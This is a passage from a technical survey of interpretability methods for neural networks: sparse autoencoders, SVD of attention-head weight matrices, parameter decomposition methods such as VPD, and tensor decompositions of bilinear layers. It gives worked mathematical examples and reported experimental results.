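| Detecting a concept with a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores show that good descriptions and successful edits don't prove that a dictionary has found the true directions. They are weaker evidence that SAEs learn nothing, because a vector can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still move far toward another direction. If $u$ is the random start and $t$ is any direction orthogonal to it, the vector $0.8u + 0.6t$ has a cosine of 0.8 with $u$ and 0.6 with $t$. With 73,728 random starts in 2,304 dimensions, the start nearest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, which raises the reachable cosine to about 0.67. So the "random" dictionary could contain rough versions of a great many true directions.

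When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. Single-latent detection got only slightly worse, probably because some of the tens of thousands of latents correlate with almost any broad concept. They describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs, which seems right.

### The atomic theory

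Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who also proved the width bounds for linear accessibility, defend the idea that true features exist and that SAEs find them. Their theorems have computer-checked proofs, and the first strengthens the classical uniqueness results. It assumes that $n$ directions with at most $k$ active reproduce every activation exactly, that every set of $k$ features occurs with richly varying values, and that each dictionary being compared satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry property. Then no other dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer than $k$ active entries. One with fewer than $n$ directions needs at least $2k$ active entries on some input, and one with the same $n$ and $k$ is the same dictionary in a different order. Peng and colleagues call the original $n$ features *atomic*.

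They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree next to a sidewalk every day could coin one word for the pair. But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalk-tree" and "no-sidewalk", so it is better to have separate words for trees and sidewalks.

The second theorem is closer to practice, because it covers SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. Order the features by how often they are active, with probabilities $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \cdots$, and consider a dictionary of size $m$ whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It contains a close match for feature $i$ whenever

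$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j .$$

The sum is the total frequency of all the features that don't fit. The constant $C$ depends on how close the match has to be, but not on $m$ or $n$. Larger SAEs should therefore recover a growing list of the most common features. The theorem assumes that exactly $k$ features are active on each input, that the SAE uses the same $k$, and that one feature being active never guarantees that another is. A third theorem allows families with one parent and two children, but it guarantees only that some latent fires at the right times, not that its direction is correct.

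The list of guaranteed features is short. If $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, its length grows like $\sqrt m$, which is 64 features for 4,096 latents, ignoring constants. Nobody can check the condition on the error for a real model, because the lowest possible error is unknown. In the first artificial test of Korznikov and colleagues, the three types of SAE that failed clearly violate the condition, since they left a third of the variance unexplained and the true dictionary would leave almost none. In their second test, SAEs found mainly the most frequent features, which looks much like what the theorem predicts.

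Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn texts into single vectors, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In the 4,096-latent SAE, 73% of the directions for the first model and 69% for the second had a match in all five larger SAEs. Matching latents by when they fire, rather than by direction, gave 60% and 66%. If larger SAEs only broke features into finer pieces, the smaller SAE's latents would have disappeared from them. More common features were more likely to persist.

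They then trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, for example one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one SAE had a match in the other. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, at most 15% had a match, and usually close to none did.

This is good evidence against the view that SAE features are mostly accidents of size or training data, but weaker evidence for atoms. The tests again count a cosine of 0.7 as a match, so they would accept the rotated latents in the two-feature example, which have a cosine of 0.71 with the true directions. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because they must be orthogonal and depend directly on the overall variance of the data. A harder baseline would be SAEs trained on artificial vectors with the same covariance but no sparse features.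 Finally, a direction that every SAE finds may reflect a regularity in the texts that the model never uses, and only an intervention could reveal this.

Both sides find that common features are stable and rare ones often aren't, but they differ on what would make the rare ones stable. According to Peng and colleagues, more latents and a well-chosen $k$ should turn mixtures into stable atoms. If the unstable latents are instead arbitrary axes in a shared subspace, as the results of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest, a larger dictionary may just add more of them. Training SAEs of several sizes on the same layer, with several seeds at each size, would help to decide between the two explanations. Until someone does that, it is safer to rely on latents that reappear across seeds and to treat the others as samples from a subspace.

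## Matrix decompositions of transformer weights

An SAE learns from a sample of activations, so its latents depend on the data, the training method and the random seed. A trained model's weights are fixed, and researchers can decompose a weight matrix without any training or data. But a matrix can be written as a sum of simpler ones in infinitely many ways, and an interpretation needs the one whose parts have separate functions in the model.

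### Only the products matter

The four weight matrices of an attention head affect the model only through the QK matrix $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$ (where the head attends) and the OV matrix $W_O W_V$ (what it copies). If the head has dimension $r$, then for any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$,

$$(MW_Q)^\top (M^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad (W_O M^{-1})(M W_V) = W_O W_V .$$

Multiplying the first row of $W_Q$ by 10 and dividing the first row of $W_K$ by 10 therefore doesn't change what the head computes. At $r = 64$, each product leaves $64^2 = 4{,}096$ numbers free in its factors. An SVD of $W_Q$ alone depends on how those numbers are chosen, while an SVD of $\Omega$ doesn't.

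Many current models use rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position. This puts a rotation $R_\tau$ between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$, where $\tau$ is the distance between the two tokens, so the head has a different QK matrix for each distance. $M$ must also commute with every $R_\tau$, which reduces its free parameters from 4,096 to 64.

In one-layer models without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues extended both products to tokens. The matrix $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, and $W_U$ turns vectors into *logits*, the scores for the next token. The product $W_E^\top \Omega W_E$ gives an attention score for every pair of tokens, and $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ gives the effect of each attended token on the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each of these matrices has 2.5 billion entries.

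The split into two circuits causes some odd mistakes. Suppose a head attends from "in" back to "keep" to predict "keep … in mind", and from "at" back to "keep" to predict "keep … at bay". When the head attends to "keep", its output depends only on that word, so it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind.

### Eigenvalues and copying

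The extended OV matrix maps tokens to tokens, so it has eigenvectors. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits when the head attends to it, which is a form of copying. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying. The calculation takes little compute because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues can be found from a $64 \times 64$ matrix.

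Eigenvalues can mislead, though. In these two matrices the columns stand for the attended token and the rows for the predicted one:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have eigenvalues 3 and 1. With the first, attending to either token raises that token's own logit by 2. With the second, attending to the first token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 4. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is 4 in both cases, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not as proof.

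Singular values do not work for this purpose because a matrix that copies two tokens and a matrix that swaps them both have singular values 1 and 1. Eigenvalues distinguish the two matrices, since they are 1 and 1 for the copying matrix but 1 and $-1$ for the swap.

### Composition between heads

A head in a later layer can read what an earlier head wrote, through its queries, its keys or its values. Elhage and colleagues measure this by multiplying the two heads' matrices. If $P$ is the earlier head's OV matrix and $\Omega$ the later head's QK matrix, the score for composition through the keys is

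$$\frac{\|\Omega P\|_F}{\|\Omega\|_F\, \|P\|_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Composition through the queries uses $\Omega^\top P$, and composition through the values uses the later head's OV matrix. If both matrices have rank one, the score is simply the absolute cosine between the direction the first head writes and the direction the second head's keys read. For unrelated heads the squared score averages $1/d$, so at width 768 a score near 0.036 means nothing.

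In a two-layer model, the clearest composition was through the keys. It explained *induction heads*, which continue repeated sequences. A first-layer head copies each token's identity to the next position. A second-layer head compares the current token with those copies, so it attends to the token that followed the same token last time and predicts that it will follow again. The mechanism worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens.

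The original diagram of composition scores was wrong. The code reordered the matrix products to save time, which is valid for eigenvalues but changes the Frobenius norm. The main finding held after the correction, but the new scores showed that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Even correct scores describe only what the weights allow, and on real text an earlier head may never write along the directions that a later head reads.

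### What singular vectors encode

A composition score is a single number for a pair of heads. The SVD breaks the connection down into separate channels. With $\Omega = \sum_m \sigma_m u_m v_m^\top$, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j = \sum_m \sigma_m\, (u_m \cdot x_i)(v_m \cdot x_j) .$$

Each term in the decomposition of a QK matrix responds to one direction in the query token and a paired direction in the key token. In an OV or MLP matrix, each term reads from one direction and writes to another.

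Millidge and colleagues explored whether the SVD of weight matrices yields interpretable feature directions. A simple check is to multiply a singular vector by $W_U$ and list the tokens that score highest. In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, many of these lists share a clear topic. The lists suggest what a direction means, but they don't show that the model uses the direction by itself.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked why singular vectors should match features. They added an attention head to the toy model of superposition and trained it to attend when one feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, $\Omega$ had a single large singular value, whose singular vectors pointed along the two features. Singular vectors also aligned with features when there were 20 pairs among 100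 features in 50 dimensions, because training moved the features that the head used until they were orthogonal to the rest.

When features overlap, their theorem gives a different answer. The top singular vector on the query side is then proportional to $F^{-1}w$, where $w$ is the feature's direction and $F$ is the frame operator. This is the best linear *probe* for the feature. For the cat and happy features of the opening example,

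$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F^{-1}w_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is exactly the cat probe $b_1$. It lies 37 degrees from the cat direction. Someone who wants to steer with a singular vector of $\Omega$ should therefore multiply it by $F$ first, or at least by an estimate of $F$ from an SAE's directions. When Franco and colleagues froze the features at the degree of unevenness they had measured in GPT-2, the average cosine between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75 even without this correction.

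In trained language models, they could only test a consequence of the match. If singular vectors match features, a few terms of the sum above should be enough to account for which token a head attends to. They tested this in Pythia-160M on heads that help with *indirect object identification*, the task of predicting "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Typically one to four singular vectors were enough, and this concentration in a few vectors developed during training. It disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so low rank alone doesn't explain it.

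Some of the largest contributions came from the smallest singular values. *Small Singular Values Matter* likewise found that the weight matrices of pretrained transformers differ from random matrices in both their largest and smallest singular values, and that the corresponding singular vectors overlap with the main directions of the activations. Keeping only the top few singular vectors can therefore discard components the model uses.

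### Tracing messages between heads

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, turned this into a method for tracing circuits, called ACC++. It starts from one head attending to one token:

1. Split the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components.
2. Project each output onto each singular vector of $\Omega$. Every combination of a component and a singular vector is a candidate signal.
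3. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight after the softmax.
4. Remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals, and the tracing then continues from the heads that sent them.

For indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, this method gave circuits with an average of 215 connections, compared with 7,086 for the group's earlier method. Most signals used only one singular vector. Across four languages, the circuits used the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language, which a list of the heads involved would not show.

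A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and another judged whether the description fitted. To pass, a description only had to fit the signal's strongest examples reliably better than random text. Even on this lenient test, only 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The low pass rate in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, counts against the idea that singular vectors are the model's features.

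Other papers apply the SVD beyond the QK matrix. *Beyond Components* uses it to separate independent computations within one head or MLP. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* uses it to split MLP weights into orthogonal rank-one parts, as a low-compute alternative to training SAEs.

### When the SVD finds the wrong parts

Suppose a weight matrix contains two mechanisms. One reads the first input coordinate and writes $(1, 0)$. The other reads the second coordinate and writes $(0.6, 0.8)$. Their sum is

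$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

the same matrix as in the opening example. Its singular input directions are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, so each singular part reads both coordinates equally:

| Input | First singular part writes | Second singular part writes | Total |
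|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $(0.8, 0.4)$ | $(0.2, -0.4)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | $(0.8, 0.4)$ | $(-0.2, 0.4)$ | $(0.6, 0.8)$ |

Neither part corresponds to a mechanism, and deleting either part damages both mechanisms. The true reading directions are orthogonal here, but the SVD also requires orthogonal writing directions.

Singular vectors may not separate two mechanisms that have nearly the same strength. In the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix, any pair of orthogonal directions is a valid set of singular vectors. Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries makes them point along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, while adding 0.01 to one diagonal entry instead puts them on the axes, 45 degrees away. Heads that detect whether two tokens are identical probably have this problem, since they have to compare tokens along many directions. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024)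 predicts that tokens in such heads will overlap with most or all of the singular vectors.

The number of parts is limited too. A matrix of rank 64 has 64 singular pairs, so mechanisms in superposition have to share them.

An individual singular vector is therefore reliable when the number of mechanisms doesn't exceed the rank, the mechanisms read and write along nearly orthogonal directions, and their gains clearly differ. If only the gains are too close, the subspace spanned by the corresponding singular vectors is still reliable. If either of the other conditions fails, the SVD still describes the matrix correctly, but its components may not match the model's mechanisms. Trained heads may satisfy all three conditions for their most important features, as in the toy model. But in a real model many heads share one residual stream, and their features can't all be orthogonal to one another.

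### Splitting weights by what each input needs

The table also suggests a better criterion, the number of parts needed on each input. On $(1, 0)$, the true decomposition needs one part and the SVD needs two. *Parameter decomposition* looks for parts that add up to the trained weights, and keeps the parts needed on any one input as few and as simple as possible.

The first version was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues tested on compressed computation in 2025. It uses gradients to estimate which parts matter on an input and trains those parts to reproduce the output on their own. APD recovered known mechanisms in toy models, but each part was as large as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from the same group later that year, instead splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts and tests whether they matter by removing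 them at random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended SPD to a complete language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta ,$$

where there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, and $\Delta$ is whatever the parts leave over. A second network predicts an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for every part on every input. VPD then multiplies each part by a mask $m_c$, which may take any value between $g_c(x)$ and 1, and compares the model's output with the original. A part with importance 1 has to stay, while a part with importance 0 can be fully present, absent or anything in between. The training loss has five terms:

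| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random masks | Changes in the output when the masks are random |
| Adversarial masks | Changes in the output when an optimiser picks the most damaging masks |
| Importance | The total importance of the parts on each input |
| Frequency | Parts that are important on many inputs |
| Remainder | The size of $\Delta$ |

The frequency term is needed because two unrelated mechanisms can add up to a single rank-one matrix. If a combined part matters at 1,000 positions, splitting it into two parts that matter at 500 positions each leaves the total importance unchanged but lowers the frequency penalty by about 10%, because the penalty grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of positions.

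In the two-by-two example, if inputs contain one feature at a time, the correct parts have importances of 1 and 0, and the unneeded part outputs exactly zero, so its mask makes no difference. No other pair of rank-one parts achieves this. If the two features always occur together with equal strength, every input is a multiple of $(1, 1)$, so the first singular part is enough by itself and the SVD becomes a correct answer. The correct parts of the same matrix therefore depend on the inputs, which no method that uses only the weights can detect.

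VPD's masks must be free to partly switch on parts marked as unimportant. Otherwise, one could invent a separate part for every training example, mark only that part as important for its example, and reproduce every output perfectly with a lookup table that has no connection to how the network works. Under VPD's masks, the parts for all the other examples would also be partly switched on and would ruin the output.

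### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 available parts, about 10,000 were in use, and on average 205 were important at any one token position. The next table shows the prediction loss with different sets of parts, leaving out $\Delta$, and how much of the original training compute would give a model of the same quality:

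| Weights | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

In a separate set of runs, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts even when the number available increased eightfold. By contrast, the number of latents used by *transcoders*, which are sparse networks trained to imitate MLP layers, grew roughly in line with the dictionary size. This is good evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting. The evidence that it balances sparsity against accuracy better than transcoders is weaker, because this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective.

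In the second layer, one attention head was a standard previous-token head, but other heads also attended to recent tokens. VPD found one query part and one key part that spanned several heads, and removing their interaction destroyed attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had it. Applying SVD to each head separately would have split up this mechanism.

VPD also takes a lot of compute. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce this by decomposing only what the model needs for chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large catch-all part. They extracted a submodel for CSS, the styling language of web pages, from a four-layer transformer with about 7% of the compute needed to decompose the full model. In a 12-layer model, they deleted and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on other text. *Weights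 Read and Write Features* (2026) instead ties the parts more closely to activations. It rebuilds each matrix's output as $\sum_c g_c(x)\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$, where $v_c$ is the direction a part reads, $u_c$ is the direction it writes, and $g_c(x)$ indicates when it is active.

### Where parameter decomposition falls short

VPD's parts are much less robust than its criterion requires. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far an adversary could push the model's predictions by masking only parts that were supposed to be unimportant. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 40 after 320 steps, which means the output was by then unrelated to the original.

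Some of this may be unavoidable in superposition. Suppose 1,000 unneeded parts write to the same output direction in a layer of width 4,096, and each picks up random interference of about $1/64$. Random masks would typically change the output by about 0.3, because the errors mostly cancel. An adversary who removes only the parts with positive interference would change it by about 6. The same gap between typical and worst-case inputs separates the decoders in compressed sensing. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that requiring complete robustness would rule out some sensible decompositions. They can't yet say how much robustness is enough, but they think much more is possible than VPD achieves.

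They also lack a general measure of how simple a part is. Rank and frequency are stand-ins, but a rank-one matrix can take part in a complicated computation. The parts sum to the weights, but their effects don't generally sum after a nonlinearity. If one part contributes 1 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes $-1$, the neuron outputs 0, although the first part alone would produce 1. A list of important parts therefore leaves out how they interact at the neurons, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on these interactions.

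## Tensor decompositions of bilinear layers and attention

Parameter decomposition gets stuck at the neurons, where the effects of separate components no longer add up. A *bilinear layer* removes this obstacle by having no ReLU. It computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them entry by entry,

$$g(x) = (Lx) \odot (Rx),$$

and an output matrix $P$ then maps $g(x)$ back into the residual stream. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed such layers as MLPs that are easier to analyse, because a single table of weights describes everything the layer computes.

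### A bilinear layer as a third-order tensor

Write $l_a$ and $r_a$ for row $a$ of $L$ and $R$. Neuron $a$ outputs $(l_a \cdot x)(r_a \cdot x)$, which is a weighted sum of products $x_i x_j$. Coordinate $c$ of the layer's output is therefore

$$\sum_{i,j} B_{cij}\, x_i x_j , \qquad B_{cij} = \sum_a P_{ca}\, l_{ai}\, r_{aj} .$$

The numbers $B_{cij}$ form a *third-order tensor*, an array with three indices. Each entry measures how strongly inputs $i$ and $j$ together drive output $c$. A ReLU layer has no such tensor. Sharkey points out that the only general way to find out which ReLU neurons are on is to run the layer.

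Now choose an output direction $u$, such as the direction that raises the score of one token. Adding up the tensor's slices with weights $u_c$ gives a $d \times d$ matrix $Q$, and the output along $u$ is $x^\top Q x$. Replacing $Q$ by the average of itself and its transpose doesn't change this number, so one can take $Q$ to be symmetric. A symmetric matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors $v_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and

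$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (v_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

The simplest example is one neuron that computes $x_1 x_2$, with $l = (1, 0)$ and $r = (0, 1)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, with eigenvectors $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, so the decomposition is the identity

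$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2 .$$

If each input is 0 or 1, this is their logical AND. When only the first input is on, the two squares cancel. When both are on, the first square contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Exclusive or, which is true when exactly one input is on, equals $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ and needs only one eigenvector.

The eigenvectors in the AND example are not the features. The features lie along the axes, and each eigenvector mixes them equally. Someone who already knows the features can skip the eigenvectors and read the interaction straight off the entry $\tfrac12$ in $Q$. (A constant 1 added to the input vector lets the same table hold linear terms and biases.)

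### CP and Tucker decompositions

An eigendecomposition handles one output direction at a time. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, set out the standard ways to decompose a whole tensor at once. The *canonical polyadic* (CP) decomposition writes it as a sum of $m$ rank-one terms,

$$B_{cij} = \sum_{s=1}^{m} p_{sc}\, l_{si}\, r_{sj} ,$$

and the smallest $m$ that works is the *tensor rank*. A bilinear layer already has this form, with one term per neuron. The *Tucker* decomposition instead picks a set of directions for each index, as the columns of matrices $U$, $V$ and $Z$, and a smaller core tensor $G$ that says how they interact:

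$$B_{cij} = \sum_{\alpha, \beta, \gamma} G_{\alpha\beta\gamma}\, U_{c\alpha} V_{i\beta} Z_{j\gamma} .$$

The *higher-order SVD* is the usual way to compute a Tucker decomposition. For each index, it flattens the tensor into a matrix, with that index as the rows and all combinations of the other two as the columns, and takes the left singular vectors. CP is the special case of Tucker in which the core tensor $G$ is zero off its diagonal.

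| | Matrix SVD | CP | Higher-order SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions | Required | Not required | Required |
| Interactions | One to one | One to one to one | Any with any, through $G$ |
| Finding the rank | Easy | NP-hard | Easy |
| A best approximation of given rank | Always exists | May not exist | Always exists |

CP can do without orthogonality because a tensor contains several differently weighted views of the same parts. The SVD failed earlier on a matrix whose two mechanisms write along $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose there is also a second slice, in which the second mechanism is twice as strong:

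$$S_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.2 \\ 0 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_2 S_1^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of the last matrix are exactly $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the true writing directions, although they aren't orthogonal.

A CP decomposition with $m$ terms is unique, up to order and scale, if it satisfies *Kruskal's condition* that the Kruskal ranks of its three sets of vectors sum to at least $2m + 2$. The Kruskal rank of a set of vectors is the largest number $q$ such that every $q$ of them are linearly independent. For dependent vectors, this is the spark minus one. In the example, the ranks sum to $2 + 2 + 2 = 6$, which is just enough for two terms. At width 512, the condition can cover up to 767 terms, whereas an SVD has at most 512.

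That is encouraging for superposition, but it doesn't make a bilinear layer's neurons unique. Only the symmetric part of each slice affects the output, and in the symmetric tensor a typical neuron becomes two terms with the same output direction. These parallel output vectors reduce the Kruskal rank to 1, so the condition can't hold. For example, the symmetric tensor of the $x_1x_2$ neuron can be written as a sum of two terms built from the axes or two terms built from the eigenvectors.

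The missing best approximation is a stranger problem. Take the third-order tensor behind the polynomial $3s^2t$, which has rank 3. Two rank-one terms can come as close to it as one likes, because

$$N\Big(s + \frac tN\Big)^3 - N s^3 = 3s^2t + \frac{3st^2}{N} + \frac{t^3}{N^2} .$$

As $N$ grows, the error shrinks to zero while the two terms grow without limit and nearly cancel, so no pair of terms is the best approximation. *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* proves that tensors with no best approximation fill a positive volume, so a tensor chosen at random may well be one. Fitting algorithms can drift towards huge terms that nearly cancel, which would be useless as an interpretation. This is a decent reason why most work on bilinear layers has stuck to eigenvectors and flattened SVDs.

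### The founding experiments

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and decomposed the matrix $Q$ for each digit into eigenvectors. Few of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke in different positions and the next two to the bottom curve, while the negative ones respond to shapes that rule out a 5. The top eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. An earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), found that keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

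The eigenvectors also revealed overfitting. Without regularisation, some of them put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to build *adversarial masks*, patterns that make the network misclassify a digit when added to its image, without running the network. An eigenvector makes a poor mask because it overlaps with other eigenvectors, so they used a row of the pseudoinverse, which has inner product 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the others in the set. This is the difference between $b_1$ and $w_1$ in the opening example, with the roles of reading and writing swapped. The masks lowered accuracy much more than shuffled copies of themselves did. For the unregularised network, changing edge pixels that are active in under 1% of images was enough to lower accuracy.

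Their language experiment used a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories, and took the output directions from SAE latents. One latent fires on words such as "not" and "never" and raises the scores of "good" and "safe". The weights compute it roughly as an AND of a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature. Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and $-0.66$, which are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as in $x_1x_2$. These two eigenvectors alone predict the latent's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the latent is active.

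Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. Their broader measurement covered all output latents at one depth in three models with up to 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a latent's activation, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most latents, counting only inputs on which the latent fired.

I would hesitate to call this interpretation from weights alone, because the output directions came from SAEs and the result depended heavily on how long those SAEs had trained. With 16 times as much training, the average correlation from two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the SAE's reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The low rank therefore depends on both the layer and well-chosen output directions, and someone with a poor SAE could wrongly conclude that the layer is too complicated to interpret.

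### Stacking bilinear layers

With two layers, one can treat each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first and decompose the first layer in the same way. The workshop paper did this on MNIST, but the number of eigenvectors grows quickly. At width 300, one digit has 300 eigenvectors in the second layer and 90,000 in the first.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid the explosion by compressing the network as a whole. A stack of $\ell$ bilinear layers computes polynomials of degree up to $2^\ell$. For three layers of width 256, the full table of coefficients would have about $2 \times 10^{19}$ entries per output, although the layers themselves contain only about 400,000 weights. Their algorithm never writes the table out:

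1. Starting from the input, factor each layer into an orthogonal part and a remainder, and push the remainder into the next layer.
2. For the connection between each pair of layers, compute a Gram matrix that measures how much each direction contributes to the final output, taking all later layers into account.
3. Diagonalise it and delete the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

A three-layer network with 85% accuracy on photographs of house numbers kept that accuracy after about 70% of its dimensions were removed. Judging each layer's importance separately misses most of this structure. At the four connections, ordinary SVD found effective dimensions between 83 and 229, while the whole-network method found between 2 and 13. The whole-network method also showed that the first two layers were nearly linear, since products with the constant input made up about 90% of their weight.

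The algorithm's guarantee bounds the error in the coefficients but not in the predictions, and Dooms and colleagues leave bounding the prediction error for later. In their comparison, bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth from one to four layers, although the paper describes their accuracy as equal to that of ordinary networks.

### Attention as a tensor

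An attention head also multiplies its inputs together. Leave out the softmax and the scaling, and write $\Omega$ for its QK matrix and $V = W_O W_V$ for its OV matrix. The head then adds to position $i$

$$\sum_{j \le i} (x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j)\, V x_j .$$

Coordinate $c$ of this vector is a sum of products of three inputs, one from position $i$ and two from position $j$, with coefficients $\Omega_{ef} V_{cg}$. These coefficients form a fourth-order tensor with indices $c$, $e$, $f$ and $g$, and its factors $\Omega$ and $V$ are the two familiar circuits.

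No finite tensor can exactly represent a softmax attention head whose attention depends on the tokens. The softmax makes the head's output a weighted average of the vectors $Vx_j$, which can't be longer than the longest of them, so the output grows at most in proportion to the inputs. A finite tensor computes a polynomial, and a polynomial with that property must be linear, but the head isn't. Normalisation causes a similar problem because it divides by the length of the input.

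One way round this is to freeze the attention weights at their values on a given text. Sharkey does this for a one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP, which leaves an explicit polynomial. The MLP's part of the polynomial has four groups of terms, because each of the two factors in a product can come directly from the token or through an attention head. *TensorLens* (2026) rewrites an entire ordinary transformer, including softmax, normalisation and MLPs, as one linear operator. But the operator's entries depend on the input, so a decomposition of it describes the model on one text and is not guaranteed to hold on another.

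The alternative is to change the architecture. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use *bilinear attention*, in which the attention weight is the product of two scores:

$$\sum_{j \le i} (x_i^\top \Omega_1 x_j)(x_i^\top \Omega_2\, x_j)\, V x_j .$$

This is a polynomial of degree 5. Its weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one, so "attention" is a slightly loose name for it.

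### Telling whether two networks compute the same thing

A transformer built only from such parts has a tensor that completely determines its function, so two models can be compared exactly. Comparing raw weights doesn't work because different weights can compute the same function. If one neuron has $l = (1, 0)$ and $r = (0, 1)$ and another has them swapped, both compute $x_1x_2$, but the cosine similarity between their matrices $lr^\top$ is 0. After averaging each matrix with its transpose, it is 1. The *tensor similarity* of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues extends this to deep networks. It equals 1 exactly when one model's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every input. The version they use also equals the similarity of the two models' outputs averaged over Gaussian inputs, and they compute it layer by layer from the weights.

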